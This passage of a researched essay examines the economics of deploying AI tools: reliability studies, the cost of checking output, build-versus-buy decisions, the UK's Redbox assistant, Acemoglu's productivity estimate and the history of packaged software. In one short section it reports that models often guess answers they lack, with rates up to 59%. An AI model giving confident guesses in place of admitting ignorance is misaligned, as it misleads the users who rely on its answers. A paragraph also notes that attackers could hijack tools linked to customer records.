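Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and more reasoning did little to prevent them. When Kelly and colleagues turned Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort down from high to low, its consistency score fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but only 3 on visual ones. An electronic invoice is therefore probably a safer input than a photograph of a crumpled delivery note. About 40% of the failures they examined were near misses, such as a count off by one, and these can look plausible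 on an invoice that should list ten reels but lists nine.

These figures don't measure the error rate in everyday work, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already answered wrongly. They also didn't let the models search the web or run code, both of which an application can allow. Human testers made mistakes too. Without a calculator or other aids, they correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions, one from each group, though they did not face the repeated tries or the variants. Office managers also make mistakes with invoices, so a fair trial would measure their error rate alongside the tool's.

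Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on longer tasks, including web research and customer service. They gave 15 models the same tasks five times each, reworded the instructions, made some of the software tools fail and changed the format of the data. Over 24 months of model releases, reliability improved much less than accuracy. Failing tools and changed formats had little effect on most agents, but rewording the instructions substantially affected how some models performed.

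Consistency stayed low, although the measure is strict. An agent that completes a task in four runs out of five scores 0.36 out of 1 on that task, while one that fails every time scores 1 because its results don't vary. The study's newest models date from mid-2026, so it doesn't cover GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2.

A dependable tool should also stop when it lacks information, and models vary widely in how often they do. Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and measures how often they guess when they lack the answer. The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was 59% in November 2026. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports October rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

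These rates cover only the questions that a model did not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and guessed on 11% of the other 42%, so it gave wrong answers to about 5% of all the questions. The test also relies on what a model remembers, whereas an invoice checker works from documents. Still, a model that tends to guess when it lacks the answer may be risky to use when the delivery note is missing, so the checks around it would have to confirm that the note is there.

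### When checking is worth the time

If a person reviews everything the tool produces, a simple rule gives the time saved on each task:

*time saved = time to do the task − time to check − (chance of error × time to redo)*

A task might take 10 minutes to do by hand, 3 minutes to check when a tool does it, and 10 minutes to redo when the tool gets it wrong. At 90% accuracy, checking and redoing take an average of 4 minutes, so the tool saves 6. At 60% it saves 3 minutes, and at 30% it saves nothing. When redoing a task takes as long as doing it by hand, the break-even accuracy is the checking time divided by the task time.

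Matching an invoice is a shorter job. Suppose the office manager takes 4 minutes to match one by hand, 3 minutes to check the chatbot's answer and 4 minutes to redo a wrong one. At 95% accuracy, the chatbot saves 0.8 minutes per invoice, or 4 of the 20 hours that the work takes each month. A perfect model would save only one more hour, because the office manager would still spend 3 minutes on each check. A better application could save far more. If its screen cut checking to 1 minute, the monthly saving would rise from 4 hours to 14 with the same model and error rate.

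The rule assumes that the person catches every error, but a quick check may miss some. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* that people need expertise in the subject to tell a model's errors from its correct answers. The office manager can see that eight reels arrived instead of ten, but may need an electrician to say whether a substitute breaker is acceptable.

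Xu and colleagues built a mathematical model of a firm in which skilled workers spend time checking and correcting AI output. When AI takes over junior staff's routine tasks, the modeled firm hires fewer juniors and wants them to know more, partly so that they can check the output. This result is theoretical, but it suggests that when few people in a firm can check AI output, the time spent checking understates the burden on the firm.

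### Does automation have to be flawless?

The checking-cost rule can also test the view of Acemoglu and colleagues that automation, unlike assistance, has to be nearly flawless. Their examples of automation that nobody would tolerate include a robotic surgeon that fails mid-operation and an investing agent that wastes its owner's money.

The rule supports their view of assistance when errors are easy to spot. With the 10-minute task, a tool that is wrong 40% of the time still saves 3 minutes. But if checking takes 9 of the 10 minutes, the tool has to be 90% accurate to break even. An assistant whose mistakes are plausible can therefore need high accuracy too. The rule also counts only time, and some assistants are worth having because they improve a decision. An electrician might gladly spend an extra five minutes with a chatbot that suggests the right fault.

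Automation removes the time spent checking, but errors now go uncaught and may cost much more than a redo. Leaving the tool unattended saves more time than checking everything if

*chance of error × (cost of an uncaught error − time to redo) < time to check*

For the same 10-minute task, with 3 minutes to check and 10 to redo, the accuracy that the tool needs depends on how much trouble an uncaught error causes:

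| Cost of an uncaught error | Accuracy above which leaving it unattended saves more |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 85% |
| 2 hours | 97.3% |
| 1,000 minutes (nearly 17 hours) | 99.7% |

Acemoglu and colleagues are therefore right about surgery and investment, where errors are very harmful. For a tool that sorts incoming emails into folders, being right 85% of the time may be enough, since someone can move a misplaced email later. But the average harm per error can mislead if most errors are trivial and one in a thousand could ruin the firm. Permissions matter most in that case, because they limit how much damage an error can do.

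An application can also combine the two approaches. Suppose that 240 of the contractor's 300 invoices agree exactly with the order, the delivery note and the price list, and the tool approves these on its own. The office manager handles the other 60 by hand in 4 hours. This saves 16 of the original 20 hours, though any errors that slip through reduce the benefit. The approach works only if the tool sends the right invoices to a person. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents had become better at telling their successes from their failures in customer service, but not on the broader set of research tasks. For invoices, the application can use exact checks in code and so rely less on the model's own confidence.

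Businesses that connect Claude to their own software tend to use it for automation. In Anthropic's September 2025 data, 77% of business use through the API was automated, meaning that the customer gave Claude a task to complete with little back-and-forth. On Anthropic's chatbot site, the share was about half. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that automated use still dominated API traffic. The data don't cover how accurate the results were or whether anyone reviewed them.

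Anthropic also found that a majority of the most common tasks across its products involved coding. Code is unusually easy to check because a programmer can run it, and many software projects already have automated tests. Rabanser and colleagues credit human review for the wide adoption of coding assistants that are not fully reliable. Invoices can be just as easy to check, but only after somebody has connected them to the orders, delivery notes and agreed prices.

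## What does it cost a company to build its own tool?

Bakers look over their ingredients to make sure that nothing has spoiled. A camera and a trained model could in principle do this for them, and Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, use the example to show why a small bakery wouldn't bother. Checking food quality makes up about 6% of a baker's duties. In a bakery with five bakers on $48,000 a year each, the wages at stake are

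5 × $48,000 × 0.06 = $14,400 a year.

The bakery couldn't save more than this on wages even if the system cost nothing to run and never made a mistake.

Svanberg and colleagues estimate that the engineering for such a system costs $1,765,000 to build and $242,840 a year to maintain. Over the five years they expect a system to last, with future costs discounted at 5% a year, that comes to about $2.9 million before any spending on data or computing. Five years of checking ingredients is worth about $65,000, discounted the same way. A bakery would need roughly 220 bakers for the savings in wages to cover the engineering alone, and few bakeries employ close to that many.

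### How the study priced 414 tasks

Svanberg and colleagues started from O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of what people do in each occupation. They went through almost 20,000 tasks by hand and picked out those a computer vision system might do, such as interpreting an ultrasound image or checking that a tray holds the right items. They ended up with 414 tasks in businesses outside farming.

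One study estimated the labour costs a firm could save by multiplying the number of workers who do a task by their pay, including benefits, and by the share of their duties that the task takes up. To estimate the cost of a system, it surveyed people familiar with each job, about nine per task, on how accurate a worker has to be and the cost of collecting more examples. A more accurate system needs more examples to learn from, and the cost rises steeply as accuracy approaches 100%. The study then added the costs of engineering, computing and yearly retraining. In its model, a firm automates a task if a system as accurate as the firm's workers costs less than they do over five years.

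"Beyond AI Exposure" found that 36% of jobs include at least one task that computer vision might do, but these tasks account for only 1.6% of all pay. Tasks making up 23% of that pay were worth automating.

Nearly all of the 23% is in large organisations. The median employee works in a firm with 500 to 749 staff, where almost none of the vision tasks are worth automating. A firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work, and even one the size of Walmart would leave 15% of it to people.

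No single cost changes the result much. If engineering costs fell to a fifth, for example, the share would still be at most 33%. Svanberg and colleagues also tried a "bare-bones" case, in which data and computing are free and a small team builds the system for $165,000 and maintains it for $122,840 a year. The share then rises to 49%. The bakery would still need about 55 bakers, because upkeep alone costs more than eight times what the system could save.

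### What sharing can and cannot fix

A supplier can build the system once and sell it to every bakery. Svanberg and colleagues estimate that 88% of exposed pay would be worth automating if one system did each task for the whole US economy. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, by some of the same researchers, gives that figure for suppliers that serve whole industries and charge competitive prices. The original paper gives 88% only for a single nationwide system, but it also finds that sharing within an industry provides most of the scale needed.

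*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, models firms that can automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. If each firm has to develop its own system, 10.8% of exposed pay is worth automating, and more than 99.99% of firms automate nothing. If the firms in an industry group share a system, 96.7% of exposed pay is worth automating. The 10.8% is lower than the earlier paper's figure, but the two papers estimate system costs differently, so the difference doesn't mean that AI became less worthwhile. In both papers, nearly all the gain comes from spreading one development cost over many users.

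Both estimates leave out much of what it takes to bring those users together. Svanberg and colleagues doubt that a supplier could win more than a fraction of a market, because firms resist change, salespeople lose most of the deals they pursue, and companies may refuse to share the data the supplier needs. They also doubt that one system would suit everyone. A program that finds broken bones in X-rays may be no use for finding cancer in ultrasound images, although O*NET lists the two as one task.

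A simple rule separates the costs that buyers can share from those they can't. Let *F* be the yearly cost of developing and maintaining the shared product, *n* the number of buyers, *a* the yearly cost of fitting the product to one buyer, and *s* the yearly saving to that buyer. If the supplier charges no more than its costs, a firm should buy when

*F*/*n* + *a* < *s*.

The *a* in this rule is the last-mile cost. For the bakery, *s* is $14,400. The other figures in this table are invented, with *F* set at $100,000:

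| Cost of fitting the tool to one bakery (*a*) | Buyers (*n*) | Yearly cost per bakery | Worth buying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 1 | $105,000 | No |
| $5,000 | 11 | $14,091 | Just |
| $5,000 | 50 | $7,000 | Yes |
| $15,000 | 50 | $17,000 | No |
| $15,000 | 10,000 | $15,010 | No |

With 50 buyers and a fitting cost of $5,000, the bakery comes out $7,400 a year ahead. If fitting costs $15,000, it never buys, however many other bakeries share the development cost. A ready-made tool can therefore offset a high development cost (*F*) but not a high fitting cost (*a*). If each bakery needs its own camera position, lighting and a few thousand photographs of its own flour, a supplier with 10,000 customers has 10,000 small engineering projects, and the bakery is right to keep having its bakers check by eye.

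The price also depends on competition. A supplier with no rivals could charge the bakery almost $9,400 for the shared part and still make the sale, leaving the bakery with almost no gain. Brookings warns that platforms of this kind may become natural monopolies, because one supplier with all the customers has the lowest cost per customer.

The same rule applies to the electrical contractor's invoices. A tool that approved simple invoices would save the office manager 16 hours a month. At an assumed $30 an hour, *s* is $5,760 a year. If the contractor's share of the development cost is $2,000, fitting the tool to its discounts, tolerances and suppliers has to cost less than $3,760 a year. That might pay for a few days of a consultant's time, but it would not pay for a programmer.

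### Do the figures apply to language models?

The vision study describes an earlier generation of AI. Svanberg and colleagues based its computing costs on a model the size of VGG-19, which dates from 2014. They took its engineering costs from a single forecasting project and applied them to all 414 tasks. About 40% of the tasks require more than 95% accuracy, but the data behind their cost formula include no system that accurate, so they had to extrapolate.

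They also assumed that a firm would have to train an existing model further on its own examples. In one of their case studies, a manufacturer wanted to identify its parts from customers' photographs of broken ones. They thought it unlikely that the developer of a general model would have enough data for it to recognise every part. Today the manufacturer could give a general model the catalogue and the photograph and ask for a match, without any training. It would still have to check how often the match was wrong, though that would cost far less than $1.8 million. Kelly and colleagues found that small visual differences remain a weak point even for the latest models.

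Language tools should be even cheaper to build than vision tools. Svanberg and colleagues expected language models to carry over between settings better than vision models do, and noted that firms often already have plenty of text, such as emails and customer chats. They did not measure how many language tasks need no customising, leaving that to later work. Li and colleagues argue that the reasoning in their follow-up also applies to language models, but they too measured only vision.

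More recent evidence covers parts of the cost. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested language models on the kinds of tasks that researchers pay people to do in online experiments. The two most accurate models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 82.5% right at an average cost of less than $0.25 per task. A much cheaper model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Preview, got 78% right for $0.03 per task. If processing an invoice cost as much as one of these tasks, the contractor would pay at most $75 a month for all 300.

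Running costs seem to matter little to businesses that use Claude through its API. Anthropic's *Economic Index* report found that tasks typical of computing and mathematical jobs dominate usage, even though they cost over 50% more than sales tasks. Price may matter more than this suggests, because the data leave out every firm that considered the full cost and decided not to use the API.

*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) points out that a configuration with a lower price per run can raise the total cost of a job if people spend more time on rework. At $30 an hour, the 4 minutes the office manager takes to redo a wrong invoice cost $2. Choosing a $0.03 model over a $0.25 one would save $0.22 per invoice, but 11 more errors in every 100 invoices would cancel the saving.

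This evidence doesn't provide a language-model equivalent of the 23% figure. That would require estimating, firm by firm, the cost of building, fitting, checking and maintaining tools for a few hundred language tasks. The share would probably be higher than 23%, because the model itself needs less work. How much higher depends on the work around the model, which is hard to estimate from the running cost.

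### What firms duplicate, and what they go on paying for

If the 50 bakeries in the table each built their own tool, they would spend a total of $5.25 million a year. Sharing one would cost $350,000. Building separately costs more because 50 teams would each have to learn how a model fails and produce their own screens, arithmetic checks and security reviews.

Much of this spending continues after the tool is built. Svanberg and colleagues estimate that maintenance makes up 38% of the five-year engineering cost in their main case and 77% in their bare-bones case, so its share grows as building gets cheaper. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) lists model fees, governance, quality checks on AI-written code, and connections to the firm's other systems among the continuing costs of an in-house tool. It argues that coding agents strengthen the case for building simple tools in-house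 but change little for critical systems.

The largest companies can afford such costs. The American bank JPMorgan Chase built LLM Suite, an internal assistant that gives staff access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. CNBC reported in September 2025 that about 250,000 employees could use it, and that the bank updated it every eight weeks while connecting it to more of its databases and software. JPMorgan was then spending about $18 billion a year on technology. It rents the models and built only the layer that connects them to its own records, and it can spread the cost of that layer over its many users.

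Bessen and Wang found that 250 firms accounted for 85% of private US spending on in-house software between 2009 and 2018, according to Brookings. The figure covers all kinds of software and predates coding agents, so it may overstate how concentrated such spending is today. Share of spending is also a poor guide to the number of programs, because one bank's trading system can cost more than thousands of small firms' spreadsheets and scripts. Still, a 20-person contractor has usually bought its software, and anyone who expects AI to lead such firms to build their own needs to explain what has changed.

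A firm that builds a tool also has to defend it. If a contractor writes its own quoting tool and connects it to its customer records, an attacker who takes over the tool can read those records. A purchased tool with the same access might be just as easy to hijack. But an in-house team has to find weaknesses itself, while a supplier can spread the cost of security testing over all its customers and fix a weakness for everyone once one of them reports it.

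### Do bought tools succeed more often?

The best-known statistic on this question comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by Project NANDA at MIT. It found that tools from external partnerships were deployed about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for tools that firms built internally. The project's researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI initiatives, interviewed representatives of 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. News coverage concentrated on the report's claim that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI.

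Critics objected that the sample was small and far from random, that the definition of success was loose, and that readers couldn't check how the researchers calculated the percentages from the interviews. They also noted that Project NANDA had an interest in the findings, since it develops infrastructure for networks of AI agents and the report recommends such systems. The researchers cautioned that the success rates were self-reported and might not account for other differences between the projects.

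One such difference could explain the whole gap. Firms tend to build when no product fits, so their in-house projects probably include the harder and more unusual jobs. Those projects would then fail more often even if building were no worse than buying. The 67% also refers to partnerships in which a supplier customised a tool for the client, who presumably paid for that work. At most, the figure supports hiring people who have done the job before, and it doesn't show that an off-the-shelf product would have worked.

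A fair comparison would follow organisations that tried both routes for the same job. The British government did roughly this with an assistant called Redbox. It is only one case, but it is better documented than anything in the NANDA report.

### Redbox and what outlived it

Redbox gave British officials a secure way to use language models for summarising documents and drafting briefings. The Incubator for AI, a team of engineers inside government, built it when civil servants had few approved alternatives. *Building better government*, the team's own account of its projects, says that Redbox reached over 6,000 users, who sent 1.3 million messages, and that it was retired in 2025.

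The UK government withdrew Redbox because suppliers had begun to offer comparable tools. According to the government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, large technology companies had started offering secure assistants, such as Microsoft Copilot, inside software that officials already used, often as part of existing deals. In a letter covered by Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026), the minister Ian Murray listed Redbox among several closed pilots and wrote that some were "now superseded by more modern, widely available platforms."

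Building a tool in-house takes staff as well as money, and the team had found it hard to hire enough people. Fudzilla's *UK’s AI ‘hit squad’ can’t hire enough staff* (2025), which relays a Financial Times story, reports that the incubator spent £5 million of its £12 million budget in the year to March 2025, including £3.7 million on salaries. The department responsible blamed the underspend mainly on delays in recruitment. These sums cover all of the incubator's projects, so they don't show what Redbox cost.

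One version of Redbox survived at the Department for Business and Trade (DBT), which had taken the published code and got it running in a month with the incubator's help. According to DBT's record, its staff could use public chatbots but couldn't put classified information into them. Over two years the department changed the tool so much that it gave it a new name. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) describes how the department replaced a blank chat window with tools for particular jobs, including one that checks submissions to ministers and another that draws information about companies from internal databases. It quotes a policy adviser who found the submissions checker impressive, but it gives no figures for time saved.

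The incubator also kept Consult, which sorts responses to public consultations into themes. It sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. Central government receives about 23 million such responses a year, and analysing them by hand takes 75,000 working days and costs £20 million. At that rate, analysing the water review's responses by hand would have taken around 160 working days and cost about £43,000. No single review would save enough to pay for a team of engineers, but 23 million responses a year might. By spring 2026 the incubator had used Consult on 26 live consultations and reported savings of over half a million pounds, well below the incubator's yearly salary bill.

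Redbox fits the rule about shared costs quite well, because suppliers replaced the part of the in-house work that was similar to other organisations' work. A general chat window needs little adapting for each customer, so *a* is small and a supplier with millions of users will nearly always be cheaper. Checking a ministerial submission or sorting consultation responses takes knowledge of how government works, and fewer customers elsewhere want tools for those tasks.

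### Acemoglu's 2024 calculation

The 23% figure has had an influence well beyond computer vision, because Acemoglu used it in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the source of the low forecast that Cowen pressed him on. The paper estimates how much AI will add over ten years to total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Its central estimate multiplies three numbers:

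- 19.9% of work, measured by pay, is exposed to AI.
- 23% of that exposed work will be worth automating within ten years.
- AI cuts the cost of the affected work by an average of 14.4%.

The last number starts from a 27% saving in labour costs, the average from two early experiments on writing and customer support. Acemoglu then scaled it down because labour makes up only a little over half of the cost of the work. The result is

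0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066,

or a gain of about 0.66% over the whole decade.

Acemoglu thus took a share that describes what firms could profitably automate with their own vision systems and applied it to work that is mostly done with language. If suppliers sold good ready-made tools, the share would be higher. The following table is an illustration, not a forecast. It changes only the share worth automating and keeps Acemoglu's other two numbers:

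| Share of exposed work worth automating | Where the share comes from | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10.8% | Li and colleagues, each firm on its own | 0.3% |
| 23% | Svanberg and colleagues, each firm on its own | 0.66% |
| 49% | Svanberg and colleagues, bare-bones costs | 1.4% |
| 88% | Svanberg and colleagues, one national system per task | 2.5% |
| 100% | Upper limit | 2.9% |

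Going from 23% to 88% nearly quadruples the gain, to 2.5% over ten years. That is still only about a quarter of a percentage point a year, and even a perfect supply of tools couldn't take the total past 2.9%. Anyone who expects much more from AI has to argue that one of the other two numbers is too low.

The estimates of how much work is exposed to AI and of the average saving from automating it both rest on research with models from 2023 or earlier, and current models can do much more. The average saving could also change with the supply of tools. A shared tool costs less than an in-house build, which would raise the saving on work that firms would have automated anyway, while tasks that only just become worth automating would add very little. The share of exposed work worth automating is 23% when each firm has to build its own tools and 88% when firms can buy them. If 40% of work were exposed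 instead of 19.9%, the gain would be about 1.3% with the lower share and about 5% with the higher one. Because the gain is found by multiplying these numbers, each improvement in the models is worth nearly four times as much when firms can buy the tools.

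## Why have suppliers not produced more ready-made tools?

If one shared tool costs far less than 50 separate ones, a supplier should be able to build it, charge buyers less than the tool saves them, and still make a profit. Economists tend to doubt that such opportunities go unused for long. Either something is stopping suppliers from profiting from shared tools, or they have started to do so and the shortage is ending.

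### Two companies that ignore each other's gains

A general purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer, is one that many industries can use, that keeps improving, and that leads its users to invent things of their own. In *General Purpose Technologies* (1995), Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg explained why an economy may invest too little in both such a technology and its applications.

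When a developer improves its AI model, a tool that uses the model to prepare contractors' quotes becomes more useful, and the tool's maker earns more. The model developer also earns more when the tool improves, because the tool attracts contractors who would never have paid for the model alone. But each company pays the full cost of its own improvements and receives only part of the benefit, so each invests less in them than would be best for the two companies together.

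Suppose a developer and a tool maker can each spend $7 million on improvements. If only one does, their products bring in an extra $8 million. If both do, their products bring in an extra $20 million, because each improvement is worth more alongside the other. The two companies split the extra money evenly.

| Who invests | Extra money to split | Developer's net gain | Tool maker's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
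| Neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Developer only | $8 million | –$3 million | $4 million |
| Tool maker only | $8 million | $4 million | –$3 million |
| Both | $20 million | $3 million | $3 million |

If the developer invests, the tool maker can do nothing and collect $4 million from the better model, or spend $7 million for a net gain of $3 million. If the developer doesn't invest, the tool maker would lose $3 million by investing alone. In both cases, the tool maker is better off doing nothing. The developer faces the same choice, so neither invests, although each would be $3 million better off if both did.

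Different numbers would change the outcome. If investing cost each company $5 million, the tool maker would invest if it expected the developer to and hold back otherwise, so the two might wait for each other. If the tool maker kept 60% of the extra money, it would invest even at the original cost, provided the developer did too.

A contract that bound both companies to invest would solve the problem, and so would a merger, since a single owner would weigh the whole $20 million against costs of $14 million. But a model developer can't realistically negotiate with every firm that might write a tool for electricians or dentists. Application makers also benefit one another. Law firms' spending on legal tools helps pay for better models, which a quoting tool can then use, but the legal tool's maker has no reason to take that benefit into account.

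The theory alone doesn't predict that applications will fall behind, but model developers have invested enormous sums, for reasons that include chatbot revenue and the hope of building far more capable systems. In the example, this puts the tool maker in the second row of the table, where it gains most by waiting. This result fits Acemoglu's complaint about sluggish applications, but several simpler explanations would fit it too.

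### The part that customers have to invent

After buying an application, the customer usually still has to change how people work, which is called co-invention. The best evidence on how much co-invention slows the adoption of a technology comes from Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996), *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*. They studied the move from mainframes to client/server computing, which divides the work between desktop computers and shared servers. In the late 1980s, technologists expected large organisations to switch quickly.

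Bresnahan and Greenstein followed 12,545 American sites that had a mainframe in 1989. By 1994, about 60% had added some server capacity, by the broader of two definitions, but only 15% were known to have retired their last mainframe. Sites that used computers for science and engineering moved first. Banks, insurers and state and local governments were among the last, although the researchers thought these organisations had the most to gain in the long run.

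The sites that were slow to adopt servers tended to have complicated systems that their own staff had written. At sites with complicated systems, a typical increase in the share of in-house software lengthened the expected wait before the first server by 10% to 15%, but at sites with simple systems it made almost no difference.

This order of adoption also limited what later adopters could learn from early ones. Adopters learn most from others like them, and an engineering laboratory's experience is of little use to an insurance office. AI may have a similar problem. Programmers were early and heavy users, but what a software company learns about reviewing AI-written code does little to help someone price a rewiring job.

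Bresnahan and Greenstein also tested the popular theory that IBM and other mainframe makers had locked their customers in. Sites with close ties to a mainframe maker started moving to new systems later, but they were not clearly slower to finish. The greater obstacle was software from independent firms that ran on only one make of mainframe. The mainframe makers rewrote their main products for the new systems, but many small software firms found their niche markets too small to justify the expense.

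The study gives some reason to expect the gap to close. It argues that costly co-invention creates an opportunity for sellers, and lists software companies, consultants and outsourcing firms that were already competing to help. But many of those sellers offered labour rather than ready-made tools. The sites were also large and had working systems to replace. A 20-person electrical contractor has less to replace, but it also has no programmers. *Adoption of New Information and Communications Technologies in the Workplace Today*, by Bresnahan and Yin, applies the same idea to newer technologies, which "permit, but do not direct, the invention of applications."

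### How long packaged software took

Ready-made software was also scarce in the 1950s and 1960s. In the mid-1950s a company with a computer got programs free from the manufacturer, swapped them with other users or hired programmers, according to Campbell-Kelly's *Development and Structure of the International Software Industry, 1950-1990* (1995). Contractors soon began writing custom programs for companies that couldn't write their own. Starting a contracting business took little capital. The Computer Usage Company started in 1955 with $40,000 and four programmers in a founder's apartment. One estimate for 1967 put the number of software contractors in the United States at 2,800, while a trade newsletter that year listed only 47 packaged products.

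Packages were hard to sell to customers who were used to getting software for free. In 1967 the contractor Informatics began selling Mark IV, a program for managing files, for $30,000. Venture capitalists were not yet interested in software, so five companies, including an insurer and two oil firms, had each put up $100,000 to develop it. Informatics had made only 44 sales of Mark IV by late 1968.

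That December IBM decided to charge separately for hardware and software, a change known as unbundling. The formal announcement followed in June 1969 and the new prices took effect on 1 January 1970, according to *intangible machines*. Mark IV reached 300 installations in 1970 and 600 by 1973. Campbell-Kelly estimates that the market for packages took about three years after unbundling to become established. By 1972, life insurers could choose from 275 packages sold by 81 vendors.

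In an oral history from the Computer History Museum (1985), a speaker named Williams recalls that even at IBM there were years of "honest skepticism" after unbundling about whether selling software was really a business. IBM sometimes wrote a package as much to sell hardware to a particular industry as to make money on the software. In terms of Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's theory, IBM could take into account the gains to both products because it owned both. But its free programs had also made it harder for other companies to charge for theirs.

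Software packages did not suit every industry. The System Development Corporation, which had written the software for America's air defence system, turned its typesetting program into a product for newspapers. It sold about fifteen copies. Newspapers worked in such different ways that most copies needed extensive tailoring, which the price didn't cover because the company had underestimated the cost. It went back to contracting and took most of the 1970s to recover financially.

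Custom work long brought in more money than packaged software. In 1987, American firms that sold programming services took in $14.2 billion and those that designed integrated systems $7.1 billion, compared with $5.9 billion for packaged software, according to Steinmueller (1995), in *The U.S. Software Industry*. These figures leave out programs that companies wrote for themselves, which he thinks may have exceeded everything the industry sold.

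The national accounts figures below, in billions of dollars, come from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products* (2025) and the bureau's matching series for custom software.

| Year | Investment in prepackaged software | Investment in custom software |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 4.9 | 7.7 |
| 2002 | 63.5 | 56.5 |
| 2010 | 80.3 | 100.4 |
| 2017 | 158.0 | 159.4 |
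| 2024 | 334.6 | 261.0 |

Ready-made software pulled ahead in 2002, fell behind again in 2007 and has led only since 2018. American businesses also spent $97.4 billion in 2024 on software that their own staff made, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Ready-made products made up 48% of the Bureau's $693 billion total for software in 2025. Their true share may be higher, since investment figures can miss programs that firms rent by subscription and treat as a running cost.

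The current lag looks worrying compared with the history of life insurance, where insurers had hundreds of packages within about three years of unbundling. Nearly four years after ChatGPT's release, most small employers have nothing comparable. The lag looks less worrying compared with the whole economy, where ready-made software still had only about half the market after 55 years. Industries also differ in how much their work is standardized. Life insurers do much the same calculations, but newspapers did not even share a way of setting type. Some kinds of AI tool could therefore become plentiful quickly while others remain custom work for decades.

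Ready-made AI tools may also come from new companies. Established makers of packaged software overlooked the personal computer. VisiCalc, the spreadsheet that persuaded many businesses to buy one, reportedly cost $500 to launch, and by 1981 it was selling 12,000 copies a month. But VisiCalc was a blank grid that users filled with their own calculations, so it was more like a chatbot than a tool for preparing quotes.

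### Small markets and hidden knowledge

A supplier of AI tools has to find enough customers with the same problem. The contractor's invoices are worth automating at the right price, but winning small customers one at a time can cost more than they pay. Suppose the supplier charges $200 a month and spends $3,000 on advertising and sales calls for each contractor it signs up, plus $1,000 on setting up the tool. Even without counting development and computing costs, it needs 20 months to recover that money, and it loses $1,600 if the contractor cancels after a year. If a hospital group pays $500,000 a year, its payments cover $100,000 of sales costs in under three months.

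Given these figures, a supplier will usually pursue the hospitals. This helps explain why small employers can go without a tool even when together they could pay for it. It also means that deciding whether pooling is worthwhile requires counting the cost of selling as well as the cost of development. A supplier can reduce the cost of selling by reaching contractors through the accounting package they already use, though the package's owner may want a share of the revenue.

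Suppliers also have to know what to build. Steinmueller found that computer makers had a limited ability to understand their customers' problems, while the customers understood them but had little reason to sell their programs to rivals. AI tools need even more of this inside knowledge. A good quoting tool depends on records of how long past jobs took and which quotes lost money. A contractor with well-kept records probably sees them as an advantage over competitors.

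What one company learns does sometimes reach others, however. American Airlines and IBM developed the reservation system SABRE together at a reported cost of $30 million, and IBM signed up Delta and Pan American for their own systems before SABRE was finished. Boeing and Lockheed were among the companies that sold programs they had first written for themselves. An electrical wholesaler might do the same with a tool for preparing quotes. It already has the prices and the order histories of hundreds of contractors, and it sells more cable when they win more work, so it has less reason than a rival contractor to keep a good tool to itself.

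### Buyers who cannot tell a good tool from a bad one

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed how a market can collapse when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Suppose half of all invoice-checking tools save a contractor $6,000 a year, the other half save nothing, and the contractor can't tell them apart. The contractor will pay at most $3,000 a year, the average saving. If a good tool costs $4,000 a year to supply, its maker would lose money at that price and leaves the market. Only the worthless tools remain, and a contractor who works this out won't pay for any.

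Free trials and refunds, the usual remedy, work well for products with obvious faults but less well for a tool that is usually right. A checker that gets one invoice in 20 wrong has a 36% chance of getting through a trial of 20 invoices without a mistake, if its errors are independent. In a trial of 100 invoices the chance falls below 1%, but someone has to check all 100 by hand. An error that occurs once in a thousand invoices and costs $20,000 will probably not show up in either trial.

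Larger customers can test tools properly, and small firms can ask others in the trade, so buyers' uncertainty shouldn't keep good tools off the market for ever. But it favours well-known suppliers and makes the first year hard for an honest newcomer with a better product.

### Models that keep changing

Application makers build on models that may change greatly within a year. Suppose a maker spends $1 million on software that helps a model read blurred delivery notes, and the software brings in $600,000 a year, so that it would break even after 20 months. If a new model can read the notes just as well without help after 12 months, competitors can offer the same feature for almost nothing, and the maker is left with a $400,000 loss. Customers may also expect this and put off buying a product that the next model could make unnecessary.

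History offers some support for this explanation, as software makers seem to commit more money once the technology they build on stabilizes. In Campbell-Kelly's account, contractors began exploring how to turn their programs into packages, particularly after IBM launched its System/360 computers, the industry's first stable standard. Personal computer software likewise consolidated after the market settled on IBM-compatible machines.

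A supplier can often switch an application to a new AI model by changing a few settings and rerunning its tests, whereas a new mainframe could force it to rewrite the program. The links to accounting software, the permissions and the price lists survive the switch, and they become more valuable as models improve. New models mainly threaten products that consist of little more than clever instructions. They give suppliers much less reason to avoid building the routine parts, such as these links and price lists, that the contractor is missing.

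### Fear that the platform's owner will copy the product

A company that builds on someone else's platform also risks showing the owner which products sell. The fear is reasonable, since model developers sell some finished applications themselves. Researchers have studied the same situation on older platforms.

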